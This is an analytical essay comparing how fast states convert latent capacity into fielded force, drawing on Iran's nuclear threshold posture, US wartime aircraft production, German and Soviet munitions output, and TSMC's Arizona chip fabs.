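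Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the bombing. The IAEA believes that the stockpile is still in Iran and that much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent lay in tunnels at Isfahan, too deep for American bombs to reach. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials have both said enrichment has not resumed.

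Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The plant matters because uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little further enrichment for a weapon. At 60 separative work units per weapon, about 800 IR-1 centrifuges could in theory finish enriching enough for one bomb in a month. Iran would need to have kept or rebuilt only a small fraction as many centrifuges as it lost.

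Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with confidence, because the condition of its enriched uranium stockpile and the number of working centrifuges are unknown. In a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. By late November, talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran still refused to send the uranium abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports.

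### Too close, or not close enough

Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Iran chose the worst possible posture. In a passage that the Korea Economic Institute quotes, he says Iran was close enough to a bomb to justify a preventive attack, "yet unwilling to cross the threshold that might have actually prevented one."

One reply is that Iran's threshold posture held for years. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line at 20 percent enrichment. Iran later enriched to 60 percent for four years before Israel struck its plants. Levite and Dalton find that governments usually put off such attacks because they fear escalation and doubt that a strike would do more than delay the program. In their reading, Israel acted only when it concluded that Iran was moving beyond the threshold.

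But those years of peace are weak evidence that the nuclear option deterred an attack. Hezbollah's rockets, Iran's own missiles and American pressure on Israel not to strike could also explain them. By June 2025 Hezbollah was broken, Iran's air defenses were gone, and a new American president was willing to approve an attack. Israel attacked even though Iran's nuclear capability was greater than ever and, Brewer adds, Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions for latent deterrence. Too many things changed at once to say which mattered most, but the nuclear option plainly wasn't enough by itself to prevent an attack.

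The other reply is that rivals left most threshold states alone. India stayed near the threshold for well over a decade after its 1974 test, and nobody bombed it. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their efforts under American pressure and could rely on American protection. North Korea and Pakistan went on to build weapons. But Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq and Syria, neither of which was as close to a bomb as Iran. Proximity to a bomb alone explains little of this, and it helps more to know whether a state had a hostile neighbor with the means to strike and no powerful protector to discourage it.

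The first half of Panda's judgment is right about Iran in 2025, but it doesn't describe threshold states in general. The second half is more doubtful. A finished arsenal might have prevented the attack, but Iran would have had to finish it while watched by intelligence services that had already found its preliminary research. Brewer thinks Israel was probably confident that it could detect a dash for the bomb and stop it in time. If Iran had tried sooner, it might only have been attacked sooner.

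A latent capability can be destroyed while a state is converting it into a weapon. The early steps alarm rivals before the state has a weapon that might deter them. Iran's short breakout time did not protect it during this period, because building a weapon would still have taken months. Israel had noticed the weapons research about fifteen months before it attacked. A state in this position has to finish before its rivals can detect the work and act on it, or protect the work until it is done, and by 2025 Iran could do neither.

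## American aircraft production, 1938 to 1944

Iran's enemies could bomb its program before it was complete. The United States took years to convert its economy to war production, even though enemy bombers could not reach it.

In 1937 American firms built about 3,100 aircraft, most of them small private planes. That year's output was worth about a quarter as much as the cans the country made. As late as 1940 the armed forces had fewer than 3,000 aircraft. But the United States had large latent resources. Alan Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* puts the country's share of world manufacturing in the late 1930s at nearly a third. The United States also had the world's leading car industry and, in 1940, eight million unemployed. In 1944 its factories delivered more than 95,000 military aircraft.

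### From the first orders to the peak

British and French orders started the expansion. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, the two countries ordered more than 1,500 American planes to catch up with the German air force, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history. They ordered about 6,000 more in April and May 1940, and Britain took over the French orders when France fell.

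President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in January 1939 for money to buy at least 3,000 planes (*The Army Air Forces in World War II*). On May 16, 1940, with German armies in France, he called for 50,000 a year. In the hundred days to August 20, his government ordered 343 combat aircraft. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Total American munitions production peaked in November 1943, and aircraft production peaked in March 1944.

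The figures below for 1940 onward come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a wartime statistical digest, and cover military aircraft only. Those for earlier years include civilian planes.

| Year | Aircraft built | Heavy and very heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | about 3,100 | – |
| 1938 | under 4,000 | – |
| 1939 | 5,865 | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 319 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2,618 |
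| 1943 | 85,433 | 9,616 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 16,334 |

A trainer and a B-29 each count as one aircraft, so these totals have the same weakness as a plain count of chips. Trainers made up nearly half of the total in 1941 but only 8 percent in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944, aircraft production doubled, while production of heavy bombers rose sixfold. By weight, output in 1944 was 45 times that of 1940, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history.

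The conversion time depends on the start and end dates chosen. Reasonable end dates include August 1942, the first month in which output reached a rate of 50,000 aircraft a year, and the peak of production.

| Starting date | Months to a rate of 50,000 a year | Months to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| First British and French orders, spring 1938 | about 51 | about 70 |
| Roosevelt's request for 3,000 planes, January 1939 | 43 | 62 |
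| Roosevelt's call for 50,000 a year, May 1940 | 27 | 46 |
| New tax rules for war plants, October 1940 | 22 | 41 |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 8 | 27 |

The figure of eight months from Pearl Harbor is the most misleading one here, because the government had already been spending heavily on aircraft plants for more than a year before the attack. Even so, none of the new combat plane plants it had authorized since June 1940 had delivered a plane by then. Older plants that had already expanded produced most of the aircraft of 1942.

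May 1940 is the best starting date if conversion begins with a government's decision. But 27 months is too short for a country starting from scratch, because Britain and France had already paid for a first round of expansion. The official historians judge that this money brought peak production forward by as much as a year. Without it, the peak might have come as late as March 1945, two months before Germany surrendered.

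They give no calculation for that estimate. By June 1940 the two allies had committed only $72 million to American aircraft plants, less than 2 percent of what the industry's expansion cost between 1940 and 1945. The money mattered because it came early. Foreign orders roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the large American program began. War Secretary Henry Stimson said in February 1941 that without the orders the country would have "only a small fraction" of its existing plants. He had a reason to stress this, since Congress was then debating further aid to Britain. The orders seem likely to have saved several months and may have saved a full year.

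All these conversion times end at factory delivery. Many aircraft then needed further work, and all needed crews, so reaching fielded capability took longer.

### What took the time

Disputes over profits and taxes caused the first delay. In June 1940 Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12 percent of cost to 8, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that the emergency would soon end and leave them with empty factories. By their account, the tax rules would make them spread the cost of a new plant over sixteen to twenty years, and they wanted to spread it over five. In October Congress allowed this and replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits.

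The industry could still take orders that summer. Britain ordered about 6,000 aircraft in August and September, while the U.S. government was still arguing over terms. Even after October, many banks and companies would not take the remaining risk, so the government took it. It eventually provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants, usually by building a factory and leasing it to a private firm.

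Building and equipping the factories took much longer than the argument over taxes. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives these averages for the time to full production:

- a new assembly plant: 31 months, with the first acceptable aircraft after 18
- an expansion of a working plant: 21 months
- a switch from one type of aircraft to another: 28 months, though the plant could go on making the old type for much of that time
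- a new engine plant: 23 months
- a car-engine factory converted to aircraft engines: about 23 months

Converting an engine factory saved almost no time, because the special machinery took about as long to make as a new factory took to build. Machinery and equipment accounted for 61 percent of the Army's spending on aircraft plants, and buildings for 35 percent.

These averages explain much of the timing of production. The government signed contracts for four large bomber plants in February and March 1941, and 31 months from then is the autumn of 1943. In September 1939 General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army's air arm, had proposed twenty government factories that could each build 1,200 planes a year. If the government had agreed, they might have reached full production around the spring of 1942. But Arnold's estimate of $7 million a factory was probably much too low, since one engine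 plant in Chicago later cost $173 million.

Nearly every large manufacturer also had to revise its drawings. Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft largely by hand and adjusted the parts until they fitted. The drawings could leave out measurements that an experienced foreman knew. On an assembly line, unskilled workers had to put together parts made on many machines and by many firms without adjusting them, so the drawings had to specify everything.

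The designs also kept changing. Manufacturers asked the government to freeze them, but crews in combat needed more armor, fuel and guns, and the desert and the Arctic required different equipment. From January 1942 the Army sent finished aircraft to modification centers, which made the latest changes while the factories kept building a standard model. The centers were inefficient, and in one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. But without them, the Army would have had to interrupt production constantly or still be using 1940 designs in 1944.

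Firms also ran short of managers and engineers. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. One study quoted in *The Production Record* lists the time needed to build up management as one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion.

None of this includes the time needed to design the aircraft. Nearly every type that the United States built in large numbers was in design before June 1940, so a country without those designs would have needed longer.

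### Ford's engines and bombers

In May 1940 Henry Ford announced that he could build 1,000 aircraft a day to a standard design. In September his company agreed to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at a new plant in Dearborn, Michigan. The company had only about a tenth of the tools the job required.

A Ford V8 car engine of the 1930s produced about 85 horsepower and weighed nearly seven pounds per horsepower. An aircraft engine produced 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower and weighed one or two pounds per horsepower. It also regularly ran at full power, so its parts had to be light and very precise. Ford's engineers at first thought Pratt & Whitney's standards were excessive, but changed their minds as they studied the engine. About 3,000 of the 15,500 workers at Ford's finished plant were inspectors. A car company had to replace most of its machinery before it could make aircraft engines, whereas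 a data center can switch its existing chips from one AI model to another.

Ford's other large job was the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft in San Diego. Consolidated had drawings for only about 80 percent of the aircraft, and some contradicted others. Ford redrew the whole bomber, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. It also set up a full assembly line from the start at Willow Run, a huge government-financed plant near Detroit.

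Willow Run delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. In September 1943 the Army's procurement command was so worried about the plant that it suggested a government takeover. Output peaked the next year. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, reports 453 aircraft in April 1944, or one every 63 minutes of working time. The Army's historians put the peak at 428, in August. On either count, Ford was building about 14 or 15 bombers a day. Henry Ford had spoken of 1,000 aircraft a day four years earlier, though the comparison is a little unfair because a B-24 was far bigger than a fighter or a trainer.

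In 1944 Willow Run produced a greater weight of airframes than any other American plant, but by then the Army wanted the larger B-29. A foreign analyst who counted Ford's resources as air power in 1940 would have been roughly right about 1944 but would have greatly overestimated Ford's contribution in 1942.

Other car companies were slow for commercial as well as technical reasons. They said that only 10 to 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry said half could. By June 1942 about 66 percent were doing war work. The companies had been much too pessimistic about munitions in general, but the 66 percent covers work on trucks and tanks as well as aircraft, so it does not contradict Ford's experience with engines.

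No carmaker wanted to give up its share of a booming market unless its competitors did the same. So the government paid for new plants, which left the existing ones free to make cars. In May 1941 it ordered a 20 percent cut in car production from August. Because the cut would be measured against the previous year's output, the companies spent the summer making as many cars as they could. The last wartime car left the line on February 10, 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor. The industry later built more than half of the country's aircraft engines.

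### The moving bottleneck

In 1940 and 1941 the United States was short of factories and, above all, machine tools. During 1942 materials became the scarcest input. The country had a single producer of new aluminum in 1938, with a capacity of 300 million pounds a year, and the government had to finance an expansion to 2.3 billion. Copper was so short in 1942 that the Army released 2,800 soldiers to work in the mines, and the government stopped nearly all gold mining to free more miners.

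By mid-1943 the United States had a substantial surplus of machine tools, and in October aluminum production began to fall because orders had fallen. Labor was now the main constraint. Unemployment dropped from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944, and the draft was taking men the factories needed. Women made up about a third of the aircraft workforce by 1943. Firms also learned to build each aircraft with less labor. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of work to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

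Officials were poor at predicting which input would run short. In 1940 the Air Corps expected engines to be the main bottleneck, but new engine plants reached full production eight months faster, on average, than new assembly plants. The board that planned military supplies estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in its first two years of war. Gropman puts the actual requirement at nearly a million tons.

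Electricity never became a constraint on production. Generating capacity rose by only about a quarter during the war, but utilities pooled their power and sent it where it was needed.

Aircraft production grew despite shortages. By late 1943 the United States had more factory space than it needed, and in 1944 the government cut its aircraft programs. Employment at the plants under Army supervision fell by more than 20 percent that year.

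### Who was in charge

Between the wars, Army planners had surveyed thousands of factories and written plans for mobilizing industry. They assumed that mobilization would begin on a single day, with a declaration of war. Roosevelt never used the 18-page 1939 version. It would have given military officers great power over the economy, and unions, farmers and many of his own supporters opposed it.

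Roosevelt created six mobilization agencies in less than four years. The War Resources Board, set up in August 1939, lasted three months. An advisory commission followed in May 1940, the Office of Production Management in January 1941, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board that August, and the War Production Board in January 1942. None of these five could settle disputes among the Army, the Navy and the civilian agencies. The sixth, the Office of War Mobilization, was created in May 1943. It could settle them because Roosevelt insisted that the decisions of its director, James Byrnes, were final.

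Many historians credit the rise in production to a rationing scheme called the Controlled Materials Plan, which the journalist Eliot Janeway wrote "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower." Officials had first tried to manage shortages by rating contracts by urgency, but they gave so many the top rating that it meant little. Under the plan, the War Production Board instead divided the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminum among the armed services and other agencies. These agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed part on to subcontractors. A factory could not get the metal without an allotment number.

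Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, argue that the plan came too late to have done this. It became compulsory in July 1943, when total munitions production was already at 86 percent of its wartime maximum. They tested the monthly figures for changes in trend and found that the growth of aircraft production sped up in January 1942 but did not speed up again when the plan began. They also found that agencies were not using all their aluminum. In the last quarter of 1943, allotments reaching the main contractors covered only 88 percent of the supply, which is hard to explain if aluminum was still desperately short.

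Their alternative is that factories take time to build, and that high profits and wages drew firms and workers into war production much as gold had drawn people to California in 1849. The first part fits the evidence well. An assembly plant took 18 months to produce its first acceptable aircraft, so the jump in production in January 1942 must have come from plants that were already running. The gold rush is a weaker comparison, because the US government paid for 89 percent of the wartime plants and banned the main competing use of the manufacturers' tools, which no government did for the California miners.

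Gropman thinks better organization would almost certainly have produced more munitions, sooner and more cheaply, though he admits it is hard to say what difference this would have made by August 1945. The timing evidence shows that the final controls did not cause the rise in output, since aircraft production had already reached 77 percent of its peak when Byrnes took charge. But it doesn't refute Gropman, because it can't show how much an effective agency might have achieved in 1941, when car companies were using up scarce metal before a production limit took effect.

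### A miracle behind two oceans

Gropman also rejects the popular idea that American war production was a miracle. He points out that industrial output grew by 45 percent from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38 percent it grew in peacetime from 1921 to 1924. The United States started with far more industry than any other country and, unlike the other powers, could increase civilian consumption during the war. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all put a larger share of their output into the war.

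These are good reasons not to credit the result to exceptional management or effort. But total industrial output doesn't measure conversion, which is a change in what an economy produces. The economy grew at an ordinary pace for a recovery, while the share of national output that went to war rose from less than 2 percent in 1939 to about 40 percent in 1944, and nothing similar happened in the 1920s.

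Gropman considers the two oceans that kept enemy bombers away the most important American advantage. The location of the aircraft industry shows their effect. Twelve greatly enlarged prewar plants produced more than half of the wartime airframe weight, and ten of them were near the Atlantic or Pacific coast. The War Department wanted new factories at least 200 miles inland, but manufacturers resisted leaving their workers and suppliers. "We can't move Detroit," said William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who ran much of the production effort. A country within range of enemy bombers could hardly have concentrated its production this way, or counted on 31 undisturbed months to build a factory.

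The oceans also gave the United States time to start expanding production. More than three and a half years passed between the first foreign orders and Pearl Harbor, and other countries did the fighting for more than two of those years. The Americans could postpone decisions, argue over taxes and replace one agency with another without losing a factory to the enemy. Safety from bombing was not essential to every wartime expansion, since German output also rose under heavy attack.

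Weapons for the war in Europe had to cross an ocean patrolled by German submarines, so the United States had to build merchant ships as well as weapons. It completed 208 merchant ships in December 1943 alone.

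## Germany and the Soviet Union: similar economies, different war output

Germany and the Soviet Union make a good test of whether a state's latent size predicts the force it fields, because their economies were about equally large before the war. The Soviet Union had no ocean to protect its factories from Germany, which invaded in June 1941, and by 1942 Soviet national output had fallen by a third. Yet Soviet war production was within 5 percent of its wartime peak by the last quarter of 1942. Germany, which had planned and started the war, came close to its own peak only about 18 months later.

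The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, estimates that the Soviet Union's GDP in 1938 was $359 billion and Germany's was $351 billion, in 1990 prices. The Soviet Union had nearly two and a half times as many people, so its income per head was about 40 percent of Germany's. A poor country usually finds it harder to convert its economy to war production, because it needs a larger share of its output to keep people alive. In 1940, 57 percent of Soviet workers were on farms, against about 26 percent in Germany. The two countries had similar numbers of industrial workers, but estimates of output per Soviet industrial worker range from 80 percent of the German level to 40 percent or less.

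Then the German invasion of the Soviet Union made the economies unequal. In 1942 Soviet GDP was $274 billion and Germany's was $417 billion. An analyst who knew only these figures would have expected Germany to build more weapons.

### Weapons side by side

The unit counts below come from Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000). The last column gives an estimate in 1944 American prices by Raymond Goldsmith, a wartime US planner. Harrison reproduces it in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988). Each cell lists Germany first and the Soviet Union second.

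| Year | Tanks and self-propelled guns (thousands) | Combat aircraft (thousands) | Guns (thousands) | All combat munitions ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.2 / 2.8 | 6.6 / 8.3 | 6 / 15 | 6 / 5 |
| 1941 | 3.8 / 6.6 | 8.4 / 12.4 | 22 / 41 | 6 / 8.5 |
| 1942 | 6.2 / 24.7 | 11.6 / 21.7 | 41 / 128 | 8.5 / 11.5 |
| 1943 | 10.7 / 24.0 | 19.3 / 29.9 | 74 / 130 | 13.5 / 14 |
| 1944 | 18.3 / 29.0 | 34.1 / 33.2 | 148 / 122 | 17 / 16 |

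In 1942 the Soviet Union built four times as many tanks as Germany and nearly twice as many aircraft. Measured by value, its lead in weapons output was only 35 percent. The unit counts don't distinguish light tanks from heavy ones, and they exclude both weapons made in the countries Germany occupied and the 244 submarines Germany built that year. The value estimate compares total effort more fairly, and it shows Germany slightly ahead by 1944. But both measures put the Soviet Union clearly ahead in 1942, when either side could still have won on the eastern front.

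Harrison also fitted an S-shaped curve to each country's output up to its peak:

y = k ÷ (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is output as a fraction of the peak, t is time in years, k is the level at which the curve flattens out, a shifts the curve in time, and b measures how steeply it climbs. For the Soviet Union k was 1.03, so output leveled off almost exactly where the curve does, and b was −1.3, between −1.8 for the United States and −1.0 for Britain. For Germany the best fit put k at an absurd 569 times the actual peak, because output rose so gradually that the curve never began to flatten.

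Conversion took about a year and a half in the Soviet Union and nearly five years in Germany, counting from when each country went to war. This starting date makes Soviet conversion look faster than it was, because the Soviet Union had been rearming since the early 1930s and spent 17 percent of its national product on defense in 1940. But Germany had also been rearming, and was already spending 23 percent in 1939.

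### Did Germany hold back?

Historians used to explain the slow German build-up as a choice. Burton Klein and Alan Milward argued in the 1950s and 1960s that Hitler planned to win short wars with few munitions, so he did not need to cut deeply into civilian consumption. If they were right, Germany deliberately left much of its economy latent in 1941, as Britain had in the nineteenth century.

Richard Overy showed that between 1939 and 1941 the German government cut civilian consumption substantially, put major resources into war production, and demanded far more weapons. The military share of national income rose from 23 percent to 52 percent. Yet in Goldsmith's figures, German munitions output was the same in 1941 as in 1940. The aircraft industry took on 50 percent more workers but delivered only 15 percent more finished aircraft, and output per worker in munitions as a whole fell by a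 quarter. Harrison's 1988 article still described a German economy "full of untouched reserves," but by 2000 he had accepted Overy's correction.

Historians still disagree about the cause. Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, list three possible causes: interference by the armed forces, badly coordinated controls, and a long period of learning in the factories.

A foreign observer in 1941 would have seen the same low output whichever account was true. If Germany had been holding back, Hitler could have ordered unused resources into war production. On Overy's account, he had already committed the resources, and turning them into weapons required reorganizing the factories, which took until 1944.

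### More weapons from a smaller economy

The Soviet Union devoted 61 percent of its national product to the war in 1942. That is a remarkable share for a poor country, but Germany's was 63 percent. Multiplying GDP by the military share gives a rough idea of what each put in:

- Germany: $417 billion × 0.63 ≈ $263 billion
- Soviet Union: $274 billion × 0.61 ≈ $167 billion

The shares are based on each country's own prices, so the totals are only approximate. Still, Germany seems to have spent about 50% more on the war than the Soviet Union and got fewer weapons. The Soviet Union also mobilized faster, raising its military share by 44 percentage points in two years, while Germany's never rose by more than 29.

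The two governments also divided their military spending differently. In 1942 the Soviet Union spent 2.6 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. This explains less of the difference in war output than it seems to, because Soviet conscripts earned very little and Soviet weapons were expensive to make. At American prices, the Soviet Union produced $1,100 worth of munitions per soldier that year and Germany produced $900 worth.

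Harrison also finds little difference in prewar preparation. Both countries had invested heavily in arms factories and heavy industry, and both had incomplete mobilization plans. By August 1939 German planners had finished only the plans for steel, chemicals and synthetic oil. He concludes, by elimination, that the Soviet advantage came from mass production.

In January 1944 German factories were making 42 types of aircraft and 26 types of artillery, while Soviet factories made 18 and 5. The German armed forces wanted specialized weapons and frequent improvements, and German industry had a strong craft tradition. Soviet commanders accepted fewer types and slower upgrades to get large numbers of sturdy, cheap weapons. One Soviet factory built 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft, more than a tenth of all Soviet wartime aircraft. By 1943 Soviet weapons cost on average three fifths as much as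 in 1940.

An argument by elimination can fail if it leaves out an alternative, and counts of weapon types depend on how a historian defines a type. The timing also fits the argument poorly, because German aircraft output grew by two thirds in 1943, before the reforms of early 1944 cut the number of types from 42 to 5. Germany must have found other ways to raise productivity first. But the Soviet gains came early enough to matter. Harrison's chapter *The Soviet Union* (1998) estimates that output per defense industry worker more than doubled between 1940 and 1942, whereas German output per munitions worker had only just recovered to its 1939 level by 1942.

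The experience Soviet factories and work teams gained by mass-producing weapons before the war was worth more than the weapons. The Soviet Union built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison, 2008) reports that a high proportion of the stock was lost at once or proved unusable when Germany invaded.

### Evacuation, hunger and aid

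Many of those factories stood in the path of the German army, and the Soviet Union had no plan for moving them. On the third day of the war Stalin set up a committee to organize an evacuation. By the end of 1941 more than 1,500 enterprises had gone east, mostly to the Urals, the Volga, Siberia and Central Asia. The whole evacuation may have moved an eighth of the country's industrial assets.

A tank factory evacuated from Kharkov was delivering tanks again seven weeks after it left. In Chelyabinsk, workers slept beside the foundations of a heavy press and had it running within two weeks, a job that normally took four to six months. New American aircraft plants took far longer to start up, but these Soviet factories already had machines, designs and experienced crews. Other evacuated factories were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. Evacuation saved capacity that Germany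 would otherwise have captured, but it overloaded the railways, power stations and housing of the regions that received the factories.

The Soviet government coerced people mainly by controlling food. In the First World War, Russian peasants had kept their grain when the towns had little to sell them, and hunger in the cities helped bring down the state. Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms in the 1930s, which led to millions of deaths from hunger. Collectivization also let the government take its share of the harvest first, so in 1942 soldiers and arms workers ate before the villages did. Consumption per head fell by about 40 percent. Forced labor in arms factories was more important in Germany, where foreign workers and prisoners made up a third of the munitions workforce by 1944.

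Allied aid came too late to explain the surge. It added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942, when war production was already approaching its peak, and about 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. But the aid may have kept the surge from ending in collapse. In 1942 output of steel, fuel and food had plunged, the country was not replacing worn-out equipment, and at least 2,000 civilians a day were dying prematurely. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union could have sustained this for only a few more months. The victory at Stalingrad and the growing supply of American food, fuel and trucks relieved the pressure.

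Harrison's *The USSR and Total War* (2005) treats collapse as the sum of individual choices. A "mouse" obeys orders and lives on the official ration. A "rat" steals food to survive, or seizes property in the hope of keeping it under the Germans. People choose whichever serves them better. If enough of them become rats, the war effort can fail even though the factories are intact, a risk that GDP figures don't show.

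### Two coalitions and two periods

Economic size predicted the coalitions' war output much better. Harrison groups the great powers as they were aligned in 1942 and finds that the Allied economies were 2.4 times as large as those of the Axis in 1938, 2.0 times in 1941 and 3.1 times in 1944. (He first published 3.3 for 1944, before correcting an error in the Soviet figures.) From 1942 to 1944 the Allies built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, 3.1 times as many guns and 4.7 times as many tanks.

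These ratios count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies before either was fighting. After France fell in 1940, Britain's GDP, without its empire, was a little over half that of Germany, Austria and Italy combined. The American economy was larger than those four economies combined, but the United States spent 2 percent of its output on the military that year.

Harrison therefore divides the war into two periods. Until the end of 1941, or some months into 1942, surprise, training and generalship mattered more than economics, and the Axis won repeatedly even though its opponents were collectively richer. From 1942 the war became one of attrition, the side that could replace its losses won, and Harrison concludes that "ultimately, economics determined the outcome."

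Overy objected that Harrison's argument left no room for morale, politics, technology and organization. Harrison replied that such problems were always easier to solve with ample resources, and that failing to solve them was fatal only to a side that also lacked resources. This is a fair defense where the Allies were far richer, as in the Pacific, but Harrison concedes that it doesn't work on the eastern front. The Soviet Union had a higher war output than Germany in 1942 with about two thirds of Germany's GDP, in large part because of organization.

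The same front shows the limits of counting fielded forces. In 1942 the Soviet Union had about one and a half times as many soldiers as Germany had in the east, and received far more new weapons, yet it almost lost. Harrison attributes this to the German army's experience and superior organization. The historian Phillips O'Brien, whose argument Broadberry and Harrison summarize, doubts that the land battles were decisive. He points out that the great powers put most of their effort into aircraft and ships, and thinks the losses of these decided the war. If he is right, the Soviet lead in tanks was less important than it appears, but the Allied lead in total resources was still just as important.

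### If the war had ended in 1942

Latent resources don't help a state if the war ends before it can convert them. Harrison calls 1942 the Axis powers' best chance, because American output was still accelerating. If the Soviet economy had collapsed that year, the United States and Britain would still have had about 1.8 times the GDP of the Axis. But the Soviet Union supplied more than half of the Allies' soldiers, and its forces faced at least 90 percent of Germany's frontline ground troops. Without the Soviets, the Americans could have kept building up their forces, protected by the ocean, but we can't tell from a GDP ratio whether they could have retaken Europe from an undivided German army.

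Winners also gained the resources of the countries they defeated. By 1942 the Axis had conquered or absorbed enough territory to double its economic base, measured at 1938 values. Measured this way, and with colonies and China included, the Allies' economic base was only 1.3 times as large as the Axis's.

Prewar GDP figures greatly exaggerate what Germany gained from the countries it occupied. French GDP fell to half its 1938 level by 1944. Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of national output from France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poor farming regions of the east. Hitler had invaded the Soviet Union partly for its food, but France ended up supplying as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory. Hein Klemann, also in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, estimates that the occupied economies together were about twice the size of Germany's but covered less than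 30 percent of its war spending.

The Soviet Union lost far more in the regions Germany occupied than Germany gained from them. Those regions had held more than a third of the prewar Soviet population, and Stalin ordered the destruction of whatever the evacuation left behind.

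## TSMC's Arizona factories and the time it takes to make advanced chips

In the Second World War, new American aircraft plants took an average of 31 months to reach full production. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory from groundbreaking to volume production. The second factory will take longer, and neither can supply a finished AI chip without packaging and memory from elsewhere.

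### From announcement to production

TSMC (2020) announced the Phoenix fab on May 15 of that year. It planned to start building in 2021, begin production in 2024 and process 20,000 silicon wafers a month, for about $12 billion. Construction began in the spring of 2021. On December 6, 2022, TSMC (2022) celebrated the arrival of the first production machines and said it had started a second fab, which would make 3-nanometer chips in 2026. (The nanometer figures are names for generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.)

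Labor problems led TSMC to move the first fab's production target from 2024 to 2025, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). In October 2024, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected volume production to start at the beginning of 2025. TSMC now dates the start to late 2024, which would mean it met its original target. "Volume production" has no standard definition, so that date could shift by a few months depending on what the company counts.

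The project took about four and a half years: eleven months before construction, about 20 months from groundbreaking to the first machines, and roughly two years from the first machines to volume production.

TSMC says its planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that construction of the fifth fab began on December 4, 2026. Only the first fab is making chips. The dates below also come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) and Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

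| Plant | Construction began | Machines arrive | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | spring 2021 | December 2022 | late 2024 |
| Second fab | by December 2022 | second half of 2026 | third quarter of 2027 (target) |
| Third fab | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | by 2030 (target) |
| Fourth fab | site work in 2026 | – | – |
| Fifth fab | December 2026 | – | no date |
| First packaging plant | April 2026 | – | before 2029 (target) |

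Builders finished the second fab in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, but TSMC didn't start installing machines for more than a year. By then the production target had slipped from 2026 to 2028. In January 2026 Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged the company to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported. In October he narrowed it to the third quarter, according to a Chinese transcript of TSMC's earnings call published by 张 in *台积电法说会*. TSMC therefore seems to have chosen part of the delay, leaving the building empty until it was sure its customers wanted the chips.

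Even the working fab is only partly an AI asset, because it is also making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. Those chips take far fewer wafers than the same number of the largest AI processors would, since a wafer holds hundreds of phone chips but only a few dozen of those processors.

### Building times in Asia and the United States

In *No Permits, No Fabs*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2021) counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production at 635 new fabs worldwide.

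| Location | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| United States | 736 (all the Americas) | 918 |

In the 2010s, an American fab took on average about nine months longer than a Taiwanese one. TSMC's first Arizona fab took around 1,300 days to reach volume production, which may be a later milestone than the one used for these averages. The averages exclude expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often prefer. Only 22 of the projects were in the United States in the 2010s, so a few slow ones could have raised the American average.

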